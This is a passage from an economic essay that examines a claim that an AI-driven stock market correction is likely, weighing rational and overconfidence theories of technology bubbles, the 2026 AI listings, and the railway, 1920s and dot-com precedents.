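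In the full model, each good result raises expected profits but also makes adoption more likely, and adoption would expose everyone to the risk. Early on, adoption is so unlikely that the effect on profits is larger, and prices rise. Later, the rise in the return investors require can outweigh the rise in expected profits, and further good news then lowers the price. In the simplified example, if the expected advantage has risen to 3 points a year, the share is worth 3.00 while investors can still spread the risk but only 1.11 once they can't, less than the 1.65 it was worth before any of the good news.

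Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 such histories, and the economy adopted the technology in about 2% of them. Averaged across those cases, the ratio of market to book value rose and then fell for five years, though in a tenth of them the fall took less than 2.6 years. The pattern was stronger when the technology was more uncertain or was adopted faster, and both seem true of AI. Old-economy shares also lost value, but more gradually.

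The investor adopts the technology because it makes her better off on average, even though her shares lose value, so a fall of this kind is not bad news for the economy as a whole. The severe consequences described in the August post come from forced selling and weak policy responses, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out large-scale investment in the technology. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that it therefore cannot explain the unused optical fibre of the 1990s, and that irrationality may have contributed to that boom.

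### The tests on railways and the internet

Many theories can explain a boom followed by a bust, so this theory's predictions about risk are a more useful test. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, new-technology shares should become more volatile and move more with the rest of the market. Beta is the usual measure of this co-movement. A share with a beta of 2 moves by 2%, on average, when the market moves by 1%.

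Pástor and Veronesi studied the internet using daily returns from 1992 to 2005. The NASDAQ index represented the new economy, and shares on the New York Stock Exchange and AMEX represented the old. They studied the railways using monthly prices from the New York Stock Exchange between 1830 and 1861.

| Prediction | Internet | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| New shares are more volatile than old ones | Yes, throughout | Yes, in every year except 1841 |
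| Both volatilities rise towards adoption | 11% to 47% for new shares and 8% to 21% for old, between 1995 and 2002 | Sharp rise in 1857, to 33.5% for railways and 23.1% for other shares |
| The beta of new shares rises, then falls | 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and 2002, then down | 0.2 to 1.8 between 1850 and 1856, then about 1.0 |
| New shares fall further than old ones | Yes | Yes: 58% against 34%, from 1853 to 1857 |
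| Productivity rises after adoption | Growth of 1% a year in 2002 and 2.5% in 2004 | Indirect evidence only |

All the signs are as predicted, and the rise in beta is the most impressive result because explanations based on investor psychology don't usually imply it. But Pástor and Veronesi had no separate measure of when the economy adopted the internet. They inferred the date, 2002, largely from the peaks in beta and volatility and the low in share prices, so the agreement on timing is partly a result of how they chose the date.

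The railway evidence is thinner. Before 1848, no month has usable returns for more than five railway companies, and the estimates of beta have wide margins of error. Prices also reached their low during the banking panic of 1857. Pástor and Veronesi reply, correctly, that interest rates had risen and shares had fallen months before the panic, but this doesn't show that fear of a railway-dependent economy caused the fall.

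### Later tests

Some early follow-up studies supported the model. Pástor and Veronesi cite one by Bharath and Viswanathan of 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. Companies that launched before March 2000 took on more company-specific risk, while those that launched later took on more market-wide risk, which is the shift the model implies. Hoberg and Phillips found support in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones, which slightly weakens the case for applying the model to AI, where a handful of companies dominate.

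Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, tested the model on the British bicycle boom of the 1890s. He collected the share prices of 143 makers of bicycles, tyres and tubes by hand from newspapers and compared them with those of thirty of the largest British companies. Volatility behaved as the model predicted, peaking in June 1896, when bicycles were already in wide use. But the beta of bicycle shares, measured on daily returns, was never distinguishable from zero, and prices did not reach their low until 1900. Quinn rejected the model as an explanation of the episode. A defender could answer that bicycles were never going to transform production throughout the economy, so their risk had no reason to become economy-wide. That is reasonable, but it implies that a new technology can produce a violent boom and bust without this mechanism.

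Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise a more damaging objection in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, for which they reran the model with Pástor and Veronesi's own computer code. The model has a simple version, in which the economy decides on adoption once, on a date fixed in advance, and a more realistic version, in which it can adopt whenever that seems best. Pástor and Veronesi wrote that the two behave very similarly, but for the realistic version they showed only the ratio of market to book value, which does rise and fall. Gutierrez and Ready calculated share prices for that version and found that they rise all the way to adoption. The ratio falls because the companies' capital grows faster than their market value.

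They explain the difference with an approximation:

log price ≈ log (price if adoption happened today) + w × γ × A² × s²

Here w is the fraction of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption. The last term is the extra value a share keeps while its risk does not yet affect everyone. With a fixed adoption date, a little good news just before the deadline can make investors who expected no adoption expect it immediately. The expected wait then falls sharply, and the extra value disappears at once. With flexible timing, each piece of good news brings adoption only slightly closer. The extra value declines over many years, and the improvement in expected profits outweighs the loss at every step.

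Gutierrez and Ready found no fall in prices under any of sixteen other combinations of the main parameters when the timing was flexible. They found one only with extreme settings, such as profit shocks that fade by half within six months. Real adoption is gradual and has no deadline, so the flexible version is surely closer to what is happening with AI. Andersson and colleagues cite the 2009 paper for the rational explanation but not this reply, which had been out for almost five months.

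The reply also includes a simple test of the theory on market data. If good news about adoption brings prices down, expected profits should still be rising for a time while shares fall. Gutierrez and Ready looked at the most highly valued fifth of NASDAQ companies in the dot-com years and found that profitability dropped steeply along with prices, which looks more like ordinary disappointment over profits.

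### What AI shares show so far

Gutierrez and Ready repeated the exercise for the companies held by five large AI funds between October 2022 and December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together. In one survey they cite, about 70% of firms were already bringing AI into their work, so they argue that the mechanism, if strong, should have started pulling prices down by now. They admit nobody can measure the probability of economy-wide adoption. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot has also hardly made the irreversible commitment the model assumes.

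There is better evidence that the risk itself is changing. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) used CVs and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists American companies hired between 2010 and 2018. Beta rose by about 0.05 more at companies whose AI investment was one standard deviation higher. Their company-specific volatility tended to fall, leaving total volatility about the same. Spending on robots or other information technology had no such effect.

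This is close to the shift Pástor and Veronesi describe, but it is small. An increase of 0.05 would raise the required return by a quarter of a percentage point if investors demand 5% a year for holding the market. The increase was also about twice as large on days when the market did well as on days when it did badly, and investors mostly want to be paid for risk on the bad days. The data end four years before ChatGPT was released, so the effect may be larger now.

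*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses much newer data, covering 380 trillion tokens (the units of text that language models process) handled by the platform OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. Borri and colleagues measured how closely each company's shares moved with growth in AI use. The most exposed fifth of companies then outperformed the least exposed by 0.6% a week. They say that investors may simply have revised their views about which companies will profit from AI. That seems a likelier explanation for most of the gain than a reward for bearing a risk that investors cannot avoid. A gain of 0.6% a week compounds to about 37% a year, which is implausibly high for a lasting reward, and in the model a rise in the required return first causes a loss for existing shareholders.

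*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a rational boom more believable but gives no reason to expect a later fall. A standard test for bubbles checks whether prices are growing explosively. When Chen and colleagues simulated markets with a new technology and no bubble, the test still detected one at least 93% of the time. They then took real prices and removed the part that productivity, technology investment and patents could explain. Explosive growth remained in the dot-com data from December 1999 to March 2000, but not in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. They warn that speculation could still have been present in the AI rally, because a boom can itself raise investment and patents and so hide a bubble. They also found signs of a bubble in the shares of Tesla and Apple.

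### Whether "a correction is likely" follows

Pástor and Veronesi write that their investor "never expects stock prices to fall". If she did, she would sell, and the price would drop at once to a level from which she expected a fair return. Across all 50,000 simulations, shares earned on average exactly the return investors required. The boom and bust appears only in the roughly 2% of simulations selected because the technology succeeded, much as historians select when they study railways rather than airships.

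The missing step is easier to see when the chance of a fall is written out:

P(fall) = P(adoption) × P(fall if adopted) + P(no adoption) × P(fall if not adopted)

In the original model, a fall in prices is likely if the technology is adopted. The August post goes from this to the overall chance of a fall without saying how likely adoption is, or what happens without it. If AI is far past the stage at which only 2% of inventions succeed, and its adoption is now close to certain, investors can see that too. The higher risk premium would then already be in today's prices, and most of the fall it causes would already have happened. To predict a fall from this mechanism, the economists would have to know that adoption is more likely than the market believes, and they don't claim to know this.

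Andersson and colleagues write that the rising risk premium "tends to prevail historically" and refer the reader to the blue line in their Chart 2. The chart, titled "Stylised boom-bust scenarios", gives no data source. Its blue line illustrates the argument, as do the yellow line, on which profit growth outweighs the premium, and the red line for overconfident investors, so the chart can't show how often any of these scenarios has happened.

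The best defence of the economists begins with the fact that a share can have a good expected return and still be more likely than not to lose money, if a small chance of a huge gain makes up for a large chance of a moderate loss. In the simplified example, an investor who pays 1.65 while the risk is diversifiable does better than with an ordinary company only if the advantage turns out to be above 2.5% a year, and the chance of that is 31%. A fall can therefore be likely even in a rational market, which weakens the objection that investors would have sold already.

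However, this defence attributes the likely loss to a technology that turns out worse than hoped, whereas the economists wanted to show that shares may fall even if AI succeeds. Once the risk has become economy-wide, a gain is also more likely than a loss, since an investor who pays only 0.61 has a 69% chance of coming out ahead. The argument is strongest for a single speculative company, but the economists' forecast concerns the whole American market, which consists mostly of large businesses that already make money.

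They could also say that they never meant to deduce the forecast from this model alone. They combine it with a theory of overconfidence and the history of earlier booms, which may support the forecast more strongly. But the rational theory adds little support for the word "likely".

The theory does better as a prediction about valuation ratios. In both versions of the model, these fall after a successful revolution. Advisor Perspectives likewise argues that price-to-earnings ratios should fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Ratios based on analysts' earnings forecasts did fall in 2026 without a fall in the S&P 500, although higher bond yields may be the main reason. A "correction of current stock market valuations" that lowered ratios but not share prices would prove the economists right without euro area savers losing money.

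## The theory that overconfident investors push prices too high

The August post has only two sentences on its behavioural explanation. Under this explanation, prices can fall even more sharply than under the rational one once investors' overconfidence fades. For more detail, Andersson and colleagues refer readers to Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein's article *Disagreement and the Stock Market* (2007) and Scheinkman's *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* (2014), a lecture published as a short book.

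In both works, disagreement matters more than optimism. Investors whose opinions are right on average can still overpay if they disagree, trust their own information too much and have no easy way to bet on a fall in prices. The evidence for this is better than for the rational theory, but much of it comes from newly listed companies with few shares for sale. It is therefore more relevant to Anthropic, the AI company that listed in November 2026, than to Microsoft.

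### How disagreement raises a price

An investor who thinks a share she doesn't own is too expensive can bet against it only by selling short. She borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy one back more cheaply before she has to return it. The lender charges a fee and can ask for the share back at a bad moment. Her possible loss has no limit, because the price can keep rising. Many funds don't allow short selling.

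If pessimists stay out of the market, the optimists set the price. The economist Edward Miller made this argument in 1977, and Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, put it into a formula. Investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between μ − κ and μ + κ, so the average estimate is μ. The letter c stands for the discount that investors would want for bearing the risk if they all agreed, and it grows in proportion to the number of shares. Then

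price with free short selling = μ − c

price without short selling = μ + κ − 2√(κ × c), if κ is larger than c

Suppose investors' estimates of a share's value average 100 and the discount is 5. With unrestricted short selling, the share costs 95 however much investors disagree. Without it, the share costs 100 if estimates range from 80 to 120, and 115 if they range from 55 to 145.

The number of shares also affects the price more when nobody can sell short. If the company doubles its shares, c rises to 10. With free short selling, the price drops from 95 to 90. Without short selling, and with the wider range of estimates, it drops from 115 to about 103, because the company has to find buyers among less enthusiastic investors.

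### The right to resell

In Miller's version, everyone who buys a share thinks it is worth at least its price. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that the price can exceed everyone's estimate of its value.

In a simple example, two large groups of investors value a share at 100 today. Tomorrow one group will value it at 120 and the other at 80, but nobody knows which group will be which. Nobody can sell short, and interest is too small to matter. Tomorrow the optimists will compete for the shares and pay 120. Anyone who holds a share today will therefore either sell it for 120 or keep it and value it at 120. Competition among buyers pushes today's price up to 120 as well, though no one values the share at more than 100 today.

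The extra 20 is the value of the right to resell, and Scheinkman defines a bubble as this difference. The bubble disappears if short selling is easy, because tomorrow's pessimists can then borrow shares they consider worth 80 and sell them at 120. If the two groups are equally willing to take risks, the price settles at about 100.

The argument repeats itself. Tomorrow's buyer also gets a right to resell, and may pay for it. Harrison and Kreps' equilibrium price takes account of this whole chain:

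price today = the highest, across all groups, of expected (dividend + price tomorrow) ÷ (1 + interest rate)

Hong and Stein describe several reasons why investors might disagree. News reaches some of them later than others, people pay attention to only part of it, and they interpret the same facts differently. Different information alone would not lead rational investors who started from the same beliefs to trade, because a buyer would take an offer to sell as a sign that the seller knew something bad. Overconfident investors trade anyway because each side thinks the other is mistaken.

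The best-known model of this kind is in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* by Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2003. Two groups of investors see the same dividends and the same two streams of news about a company. Each group favours a different stream and believes that stream's random error is σ ÷ φ, when it is really σ. If φ is 2, they treat the news as four times as precise as it is. Each group knows what the other thinks and disregards it. As news arrives, the groups take turns being more optimistic, and the shares pass back and forth between them.

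The value of the right to resell, q, then depends on x, the amount by which the other group's estimate of the company's current earning power exceeds the owner's:

q(x) = the highest expected value of [x at sale ÷ (r + λ) + q(x at sale)] × e^(−r × time until sale)

Here r is the interest rate and λ is the speed at which earning power returns to normal. The first term in the square brackets is the owner's gain from selling to someone more hopeful. The second is what the buyer pays for her own right to resell, so q appears on both sides of the equation.

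The bubble is larger when investors are more overconfident and when the company's profits are more uncertain. In Scheinkman and Xiong's numerical example, a tax of more than 1% on each trade shrinks the bubble by only about 10%, because owners sell less often but gain more each time. Rational investors would not necessarily bring the price down either. They may be willing to pay more than overconfident investors, because they better understand how much opinions will change, and therefore how much the right to resell is worth.

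In the model, the degree of overconfidence, φ, never changes, and the price moves around a level that is permanently too high. The model therefore doesn't produce the boom and bust that the August post describes, and a lasting fall needs an outside cause. Andersson and colleagues assume that the cause is fading confidence, which is plausible but hard to observe. An increase in the number of shares for sale, or cheaper short selling, could have the same effect, and anybody can observe those.

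### Trading and new shares in the dot-com boom

The resale theory implies that high prices and heavy trading should come together, unlike the rational model from the previous section, in which the one typical investor has nobody to trade with. High prices and heavy trading did coincide in the dot-com boom. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson (2003) studied several hundred internet companies, which at their height made up 6% of the American market's value but 20% of its trading, according to Scheinkman and Xiong's survey. A dollar's worth of internet shares changed hands about four times as often as a dollar's worth of other shares. Trading also increased before the crash of 1929. In a lecture reported by the Becker Friedman Institute in *Speculation, Trading and Bubbles*, Scheinkman said that annual turnover on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 100% of all shares in 1925–1927 to more than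 140% in 1928–1929.

Lock-ups provide a better test of the theory than trading volume, because a new technology also raises volume by bringing more news and more first-time investors. When a company goes public, its founders, employees and early backers usually promise not to sell their shares for a fixed period, typically 180 days, so at first only a small part of the company trades. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) adds lock-ups to the resale model. In that version, the price can drop when a lock-up ends, even though everyone knows the date, because overconfident investors expect insiders to share their enthusiasm and then see them sell.

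Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001) examined 1,948 lock-ups from 1988 to 1997. When a lock-up ended, average trading volume rose permanently by 40%, and the share price fell by 1.5% over three days after allowing for the market's movement. Because the date was public, rational investors should have adjusted the price long before. The result supports the theory that overpriced shares are sensitive to supply, but the fall was much smaller than a crash.

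The effect could be larger when many lock-ups end together. A later version of *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* cites Ofek and Richardson's finding that the number of tradeable internet shares rose dramatically while their prices were collapsing. The added shares may have contributed to the collapse, but the Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates and many internet companies were running out of cash. *Shorting in Speculative Markets* (Nutz and Scheinkman, 2020) notes that the South Sea Company more than doubled its outstanding shares during its bubble, which lasted less than a year. Parliament passed the Bubble Act of 1720 at the company's request, limiting rival companies' access to the same investors' money.

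### What happens when pessimists can sell

Short selling works like new supply, because short sellers put borrowed shares on the market. Nutz and Scheinkman apply this to American mortgage securities. In 2005 banks standardised contracts that pay out if one of these securities defaults, known as credit default swaps, and in 2006 an index of such contracts began trading. Pessimists could now bet against mortgages cheaply and on a large scale, and prices collapsed in 2007. In Nutz and Scheinkman's model, an unexpected drop in the cost of short selling can burst a bubble. But borrowers were also failing to repay, so cheaper short selling was at most part of the cause.

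The same paper also weakens the general argument by showing that disagreement doesn't always make shares too expensive. In the earlier models, an investor can enlarge a holding without each extra share becoming more costly or risky to hold. Without that assumption, an investor may prefer to buy a little now and wait for a better chance to buy more. If this option to delay is worth more than the right to resell, the price can be lower than if nobody could ever resell, even when short selling is impossible.

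Shares in most large companies are also easy to short. Gene D'Avolio (2002) found that a big lender of American shares charged an average fee of about 0.25% a year in 2000 and 2001, weighted by the value of the loans. An investor who thinks Microsoft is overpriced can afford that, and is more likely to be put off by the risk that the price will rise further before it falls, or that the rules will change. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read* (2014), Scheinkman recalls that American regulators banned short sales of financial shares after the credit bubble burst, and that France, Italy, Spain and Belgium did so in August 2011. Short sellers lost money when they had to close their positions, and Scheinkman expects investors to remember it. These obstacles are much weaker than the complete ban on short selling in the models.

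### Signs of disagreement in the AI boom

Investors have plenty of room to disagree about AI shares. In the foreword to its November 2026 Review, the ECB wrote that circular financing, in which AI firms fund their own customers or suppliers, makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. Opinions differ even among people who hold the shares. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers in October 2025, 54% said AI shares were in a bubble, yet they kept only 3.8% of their portfolios in cash. The resale theory predicts that investors will hold shares they consider overpriced. But managers also have reason to hold such shares if they will lose clients by trailing an index for a year, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

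Trading volumes fit the theory for only some of the Magnificent Seven. At 2025's average volumes, Tesla's shares changed hands roughly seven times a year, Nvidia's about twice and Microsoft's less than once. Automated trading inflates such figures, so comparing them with those from 2000 means little, but the differences between the companies are more informative. Tesla, the most heavily traded of the three, is also one of the two companies in whose shares Chen and colleagues found signs of a bubble.

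Europeans' money flows are harder to interpret. *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026), a study for the ECB's May 2026 Review, analyses weekly flows into and out of share funds based in the euro area from January 2007 to May 2026. Its statistical model divides these flows among five causes, including interest rate policy and investors' appetite for risk. In recent years, the main cause of inflows into American shares was news about the US economy, including the AI investment boom. Flows into American technology funds also reacted more strongly to shocks than flows into broader funds.

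The study is good evidence that money could leave technology funds quickly, but weak evidence that it came in because investors were overconfident. Baudino and colleagues set up their model so that good news must bring money in, which means that only the size of the reactions is a finding. They can't tell whether technology funds are more sensitive because their shares are expensive or because the industry is cyclical. If AI had made investors unusually excitable, the reactions should have grown after the pandemic, when technology shares took off, but they found no statistically significant change. Net purchases also accounted for only about 30% of the growth in euro area holdings of American shares between 2015 and 2025. The other 70% came from changes in value, mainly rising prices.

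### New supply in 2026

The supply of AI shares is growing fast. The Financial Times column *SpaceX IPO will not break capital markets but add to strains* expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to raise about $170 billion in total from their initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public, at valuations that might exceed $4 trillion. Only about 4% of the three companies would be for sale at first. Cambridge Associates' *Do mega IPOs from companies like SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic* likewise expected SpaceX to raise less than 5% of its intended value. In the resale model, prices are most likely to be too high at this stage, when few shares are available and most have yet to reach the market.

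Index funds complicate the comparison with 2000. They buy whatever is in their index, at any price, and several index providers have changed their rules to admit very large newly listed companies sooner. Since May 2026, a new company that would rank among the forty largest in the Nasdaq 100 can join after 15 trading days, and the index no longer has a rule that at least 10% of a company's shares must be freely tradeable, according to Financial Investigator's *Ethenea* (2026). FTSE Russell now admits the largest new companies after five days, according to Morgan's *Mega-cap IPOs* (2026). S&P considered looser rules but kept its old ones.

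TD's *Mega-Cap IPOs* notes that most indices weight a newly listed company by its tradeable shares, so index funds have to buy more of it as lock-ups end. This gives insiders buyers just when they want to sell. But unless savers put in new money, the funds must pay for these purchases by selling a little of everything else they hold. The extra supply may then lower the share prices of Nvidia and Microsoft as much as the newcomer's. The ECB's November Review includes a special feature on the subject, Scommegna's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (2026).

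Anthropic's listing on 19 November is an early case. The company sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed at about $97, according to trend.at's *Europas Börsen stark im Minus, Anthropic-Euphorie verpufft* (2026). By the close, investors who bought at the opening price had lost 13%, while those who received shares in the offering had gained 17%.

A 17% gain on the first day is ordinary, so the jump and the slide need not have been a small bubble. Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida who keeps the standard records of American listings, puts the average first-day gain at about 19% since 1980 and about 65% in 1999 and 2000. Technology shares were also falling that week for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic, including worries about interest rates and data-centre construction.

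The end of the lock-up will be a better test. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, according to Evelyn Partners' *IPO fever*. At that value, selling 5% of the company would put about $48 billion of shares on the market and leave more than $900 billion with insiders and early investors. A customary lock-up of 180 days would end in mid-May 2027. A sharp fall in the share price then, without bad news about the business, would be good evidence that a shortage of shares had been holding the price up.

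### Measuring overconfidence before a fall

The main objection to the theory is that it is easy to call investors overconfident after prices have fallen. An investor who paid $115 for Anthropic will look foolish if the company fails and farsighted if it doubles its profits every year, though she knew the same things in both cases. If economists infer overconfidence from a crash and then use it to explain the crash, their argument is circular.

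Psychologists and economists have independent evidence that people overestimate what they know. Hirshleifer and Daniel review it in *Overconfident investors, predictable returns, and excessive trading* (2015), and note that individuals and professional managers trade aggressively even when this brings high risk and low returns after costs. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. This evidence shows that overconfidence is common and expensive, but not that it was unusually high in August 2026.

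A stronger reply comes from the bubble in Chinese warrants between 2005 and 2008. Wei Xiong and Jialin Yu studied it, and a CFA Institute review of Scheinkman's book mentions it. Some of these warrants gave the right to sell a share at a fixed price far below its market price, and were certain to expire worthless. Investors, who could not sell them short, still paid substantial prices for them and traded each one more than three times a day on average. These prices were clearly too high, even without a later crash as evidence. It is much harder to tell whether AI companies are overpriced, since nobody knows what their profits will be in 2035.

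Economists can also measure disagreement in advance, from the spread of analysts' forecasts of companies' long-term growth. In American data, when the spread has been one standard deviation wider than usual, the expected market return over the following year has been about 6.6 percentage points lower. Economists can test the theory's predictions using this spread, trading volume, the cost of short selling and the dates on which lock-ups end.

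But none of these measures gives the probability of a correction. Scheinkman writes, in the passage that Equitable Growth reprints, that "we know next to nothing about false positives", meaning booms with heavy trading or high borrowing that did not end badly. Andersson and colleagues would need to know how many such booms there have been to call a correction likely.

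## The record of earlier technology booms

Since Scheinkman wrote that in 2014, several economists have counted both the booms that ended well and those that ended badly. About half of the American industries with the fastest-rising shares crashed within two years. About one in ten of the national stock markets that doubled in three years had lost half its value five years later. Andersson and colleagues rely instead on three precedents: the railways; electricity and radio; and the internet. They write that in each case valuations rose strongly "before falling sharply". They don't cite the counts for industries or national markets.

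All three falls happened, but they had different causes and did very different amounts of damage.

### British railways in the 1840s

The economists refer to "the railway boom of the 19th century", though Britain alone had three, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. Historians call the second the Railway Mania. Share prices roughly doubled in a few years, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, and then fell for more than four. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that the best-known index fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849.

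Railway investors usually paid a small deposit for a share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company called in as it built. Someone who paid £5 towards a £50 share in 1845 could still owe £45 in the middle of the slump that followed. Established railways also raised money by issuing new classes of shares and borrowing. Much of the spending therefore came after share prices had peaked. Railway investment reached £44 million in 1847, according to The Property Chronicle, and FocusEconomics puts it at 7% of GDP at its height, half of all investment in the country.

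Promoters promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Odlyzko finds that the lines typically cost 50% to 100% more and brought in only £1,000 to £1,500. Before running costs, investors had expected a return of 10% and got 2.5% to 5%. He considers accounting fraud a minor cause, although many histories blame it. His earlier paper, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), argues that investors had trustworthy figures at the time showing that demand would fall short. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* (2010), Campbell and Turner built a daily share index for 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for the theory that shares fell because investors rationally demanded a higher risk premium, and ordinary disappointment over profits explains the fall well enough.

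The railways themselves were a success. Mileage tripled between 1844 and 1851, and Odlyzko's figures for mileage and revenue per mile, multiplied together, suggest that the industry's annual income doubled, from about £7 million to £15 million. Shareholders lost money because the network grew faster than its income. Britain also had a financial panic in October 1847, but historians mostly blame failed harvests, the cost of importing grain and the Bank of England's handling of credit, with instalments due on railway shares adding to the strain.

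### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose about sixfold between August 1921 and September 1929. By July 1932 it had lost 89%, and it did not regain its 1929 peak until 1954. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at their peak and $15 in 1932. Even with dividends included, they did not recover until the 1960s.

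People in the 1920s had good reason to be excited about electricity and radio. An article on technology bubbles in Financial History (2021) describes corporate profits as impressive throughout the decade. Roughly a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and two thirds in 1930, and by 1940 about four in five households owned a radio. But investors bought many of the shares with borrowed money. Brokers lent to their customers using money borrowed from banks and from industrial companies, which found they could earn more by lending to speculators than by expanding their own business. Electricity companies were owned through layers of holding companies, each with its own debts.

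The 1929 crash is the weakest of the three precedents for a fall caused by technology. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups*, estimated how the stock market valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939, and found that innovation was an important driver of the boom. If investors had lost faith in new technology during the crash, the market value of patents should have dropped further than that of factories and machines. Nicholas found no significant change in their relative value, so investors seem to have marked down both by similar proportions.

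In the Great Depression that followed, unemployment reached about a quarter of the American workforce, and some 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The share boom probably did not cause all of this damage. The recession had begun in August 1929, before the crash, as the newsletter Capital Gains points out. No large bank failed that October, and New York banks took over many of the loans that other lenders were calling in from brokers. The waves of bank failures started a year later, and the best-known explanation, from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, is that the Federal Reserve let the money supply shrink by about a third.

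### The internet in the 1990s

The NASDAQ index closed at 1,005 on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape went public. It reached 5,132 in March 2000, then fell 77% to 1,185 by September 2002. Goldfarb and Kirsch put the lost market value at $4.4 trillion and note that the index, adjusted for inflation, did not recover until January 2018. An index of 400 internet companies rose tenfold in little more than two years and lost 80% in the next nine months. The broader S&P 500 fell by about half.

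Most internet companies spent money they had raised from shareholders. The online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although its sales for all of 1999 equalled one day's sales at Toys "R" Us. It closed in March 2001. But telephone and cable companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 with about $41 billion of debt.

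The United States had a short, mild recession in 2001, and unemployment rose from about 4% to about 6%. Banks absorbed their losses on telecoms loans without a crisis, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply. Most of what the internet's promoters had predicted later happened, though the gains often went to different shareholders.

### Why the damage differed

In *Boom and Bust* (2020), William Quinn and John Turner compare a bubble to a fire. Easily traded assets are the oxygen, money and credit are the fuel, and speculation is the heat, while a new technology or a government decision provides the spark. They argue that the harm afterwards depends largely on how involved banks are.

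A fall in share prices does more damage when banks have lent investors the money to buy the shares. If an investor buys €100 of shares with her own savings and they fall by 40%, she loses €40 and her bank is unaffected. If the bank lent her €90 of the price and she has nothing else, she loses her €10 and the bank loses €30. A bank typically holds a few euros of its own capital for every €100 it has lent, so such losses on a small part of its lending can stop it from lending to anybody else. Estimates of the output lost in banking crises since 1970 range from 15% to 25% of a year's GDP, far more than the United States lost in 2001.

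The British railway boom of the 1860s shows that a technology boom can also harm the banks. Odlyzko estimates that it absorbed capital worth 15% to 20% of GDP, much like the boom of the 1840s. This time railway companies and their contractors relied on elaborate short-term credit, and in 1866 the collapse of the London finance house Overend, Gurney set off a banking panic. Railway shares had fallen much further after the 1840s boom, but with less harm to the banks.

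The internet boom, the best documented of the three precedents, only weakly supports the August post's warning of severe consequences. A 77% fall in technology shares led to a mild recession in the United States, where it started. The severity of the consequences in 2026 depends on who has borrowed and from whom, and the size of the fall in share prices is a poor guide to that.

### How often industries crash after a boom

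Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They looked for industries of at least ten companies where shares overall had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a return of at least 50% over five years. They recorded the first month in which an industry met these conditions and did not count that industry again for two years.

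This gave 40 booms since 1928. Greenwood and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years. By that definition 21 of the 40 crashed and 19 did not. In an ordinary two-year period, the chance of such a crash is 14%. It rises steeply with the size of the boom:

| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | Number of booms | Crashed within two years | Gained at least 40% more than safe bills over two years |
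|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

Outside the United States, 53 of 107 comparable booms crashed, though there the ordinary chance was already 24%.

Average returns after a boom were close to those of the market, as Fama had argued. Over two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%, so the average for the whole group was almost exactly zero. Even in the booms that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before the peak. One German industry met the conditions in March 1998, 23 months before the peak. Greenwood and colleagues count it as a crash, but an investor who bought then and held for two years gained 81%.

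Returns "close to those of the market" were still poor, because the whole American market also did badly after these booms. It returned 0% over two years on average, 10 percentage points less than safe government bills. This matters for the August post, which is about the whole market. The evidence is thin, however, because many of the 40 booms happened together. The 21 crashes fall into about eight clusters, with four industries from 1928–29 and five from 1999–2000.

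Greenwood and colleagues also compared the booms that crashed with those that didn't. Crashes were more common when volatility was rising, when companies were selling many new shares, when prices had risen abruptly, when younger companies' shares had risen most and when the market's CAPE ratio had gone up. This year's large share sales are therefore a bad sign. Heavy trading did not distinguish the two groups, which counts somewhat against the resale theory. Revenue growth did not distinguish them either, at least in the American data, so AI companies' fast revenue growth offers less protection than it seems to.

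### How often whole markets crash

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, asked the same question about national stock markets. He used yearly returns since 1900 for about forty countries, including markets that wars and revolutions had closed, and looked for markets that doubled in one or three years.

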